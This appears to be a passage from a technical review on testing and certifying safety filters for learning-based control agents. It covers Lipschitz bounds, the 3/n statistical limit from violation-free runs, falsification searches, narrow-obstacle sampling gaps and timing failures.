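Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant L_f by sampling many pairs of states and dividing the distance between the next states by the distance between the current ones. As they state, the largest ratio is a lower bound on L_f, but the check needs an upper bound. If the true L_f were 2 instead of their estimate of 1.43, the spacing for γ = 0.4 would have to be 22 percent smaller, and a two-dimensional grid would need about 1.6 times as many samples. Until someone proves an upper bound for L_f, the result is strong evidence that the agent is safe at all times, but it doesn't certify this.

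The reviewer should also ask what each constant depends on. L_f describes the system together with its controller, and the sampling-time bound of Brunke and colleagues contains a Lipschitz constant of the policy. A certificate that uses a constant that depends on the policy applies to only one version of it, and more training can invalidate the certificate.

If the model comes from data, the safety claim also needs a guarantee for states and actions outside the data. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews methods that provide such guarantees and the assumptions they need.

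### What test runs can show

Suppose a run has a probability p of containing a violation. The chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who report no complications in n cases, with n above 30, use 3/n as the upper limit on the risk. For an agent that completes 1,000 runs without a violation, this formula gives a limit of about 0.3 percent per run. A tester would need three million runs without a violation to bring the limit down to one in a million.

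The limit applies only to the distribution of starting states, obstacles and disturbances that the tester sampled the runs from. It also covers only violations that the tester can detect from the log.

The runs must also be independent. Yun and colleagues trained ten agents and tested each in 1,000 episodes. With no violation in 10,000 episodes, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.03 percent per episode, averaged over these ten agents. But because there were only ten training runs, by the exact formula up to 26 percent of new runs could produce an agent that fails such a test. A safety claim based on the tests alone would therefore depend on how well training goes, although their own argument for safety doesn't.

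*Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports its results well. It gives a safe rate of 98.0 percent over 1,000 simulated races, with a 95 percent interval from 96.9 to 98.7. A more cautious filter reached 98.2 percent, with an interval from 97.2 to 98.9, so the races show no clear difference in safety between the two.

The test also has to use the same agent that will be deployed. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained quadrotor agent, the share of safe episodes fell from 100 percent to zero.

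### Tests aimed at weak points

Random runs seldom reach the states where a sampled filter is most likely to fail. *D4+* (2025) distinguishes ordinary testing from falsification, which is a deliberate search for a counterexample. The search varies the starting state and the inputs to make the lowest value of h during the run as small as possible. It ends when it finds a violation or uses up its budget, as *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes. If the search finds no violation, the 3/n limit does not apply, because the runs are neither independent nor drawn from normal operating conditions.

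To test motion along the boundary, the evaluator should start the agent on a part of the boundary that curves around it and propose top speed along the tangent. The test should run for many steps, because drift past the boundary can take time to build up. The evaluator should then repeat it in corners where two constraints meet.

A collision check that looks only at the agent's sampled positions can miss an obstacle narrower than vT, the distance the agent covers in one hold of length T at speed v. For example, an agent that takes 10 cm steps straight across a 2 cm wide obstacle is sampled inside it on only one crossing in five. A test of the safety claim should therefore include obstacles this narrow and vary where along the agent's path each hold begins. To catch every straight crossing, the interval between checks has to be shorter than the obstacle's width divided by the agent's speed.

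**States where the action barely affects h.** If the available actions fill a ball of radius u_max, an analysis by Brunke and colleagues shows that the derivative condition accepts all of them wherever

|L_g h|·u_max < L_f h + α(h)

The tester should look for states near the boundary that satisfy this inequality, start the system in each one, and propose the largest action in each direction.

One test is to double the period T but keep the margin calculated for the original period. In the disc with a = 1 per second, the second-derivative margin for T = 0.1 s is 0.1. With that margin at T = 0.2 s, an agent that circles at full speed should settle 4.9 cm outside the disc. If the test shows no violation, it is probably also too mild to reveal a missing margin at the original period. Recalculating the margin for the longer period should then keep the agent inside the disc or make the filter report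 that it has no solution.

The timing can also fail during operation. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates, feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the optimisation fails among the requirements for a safety filter. A tester can check all three near the boundary by delaying a measurement, reducing the available force and stopping the solver before it returns an action.
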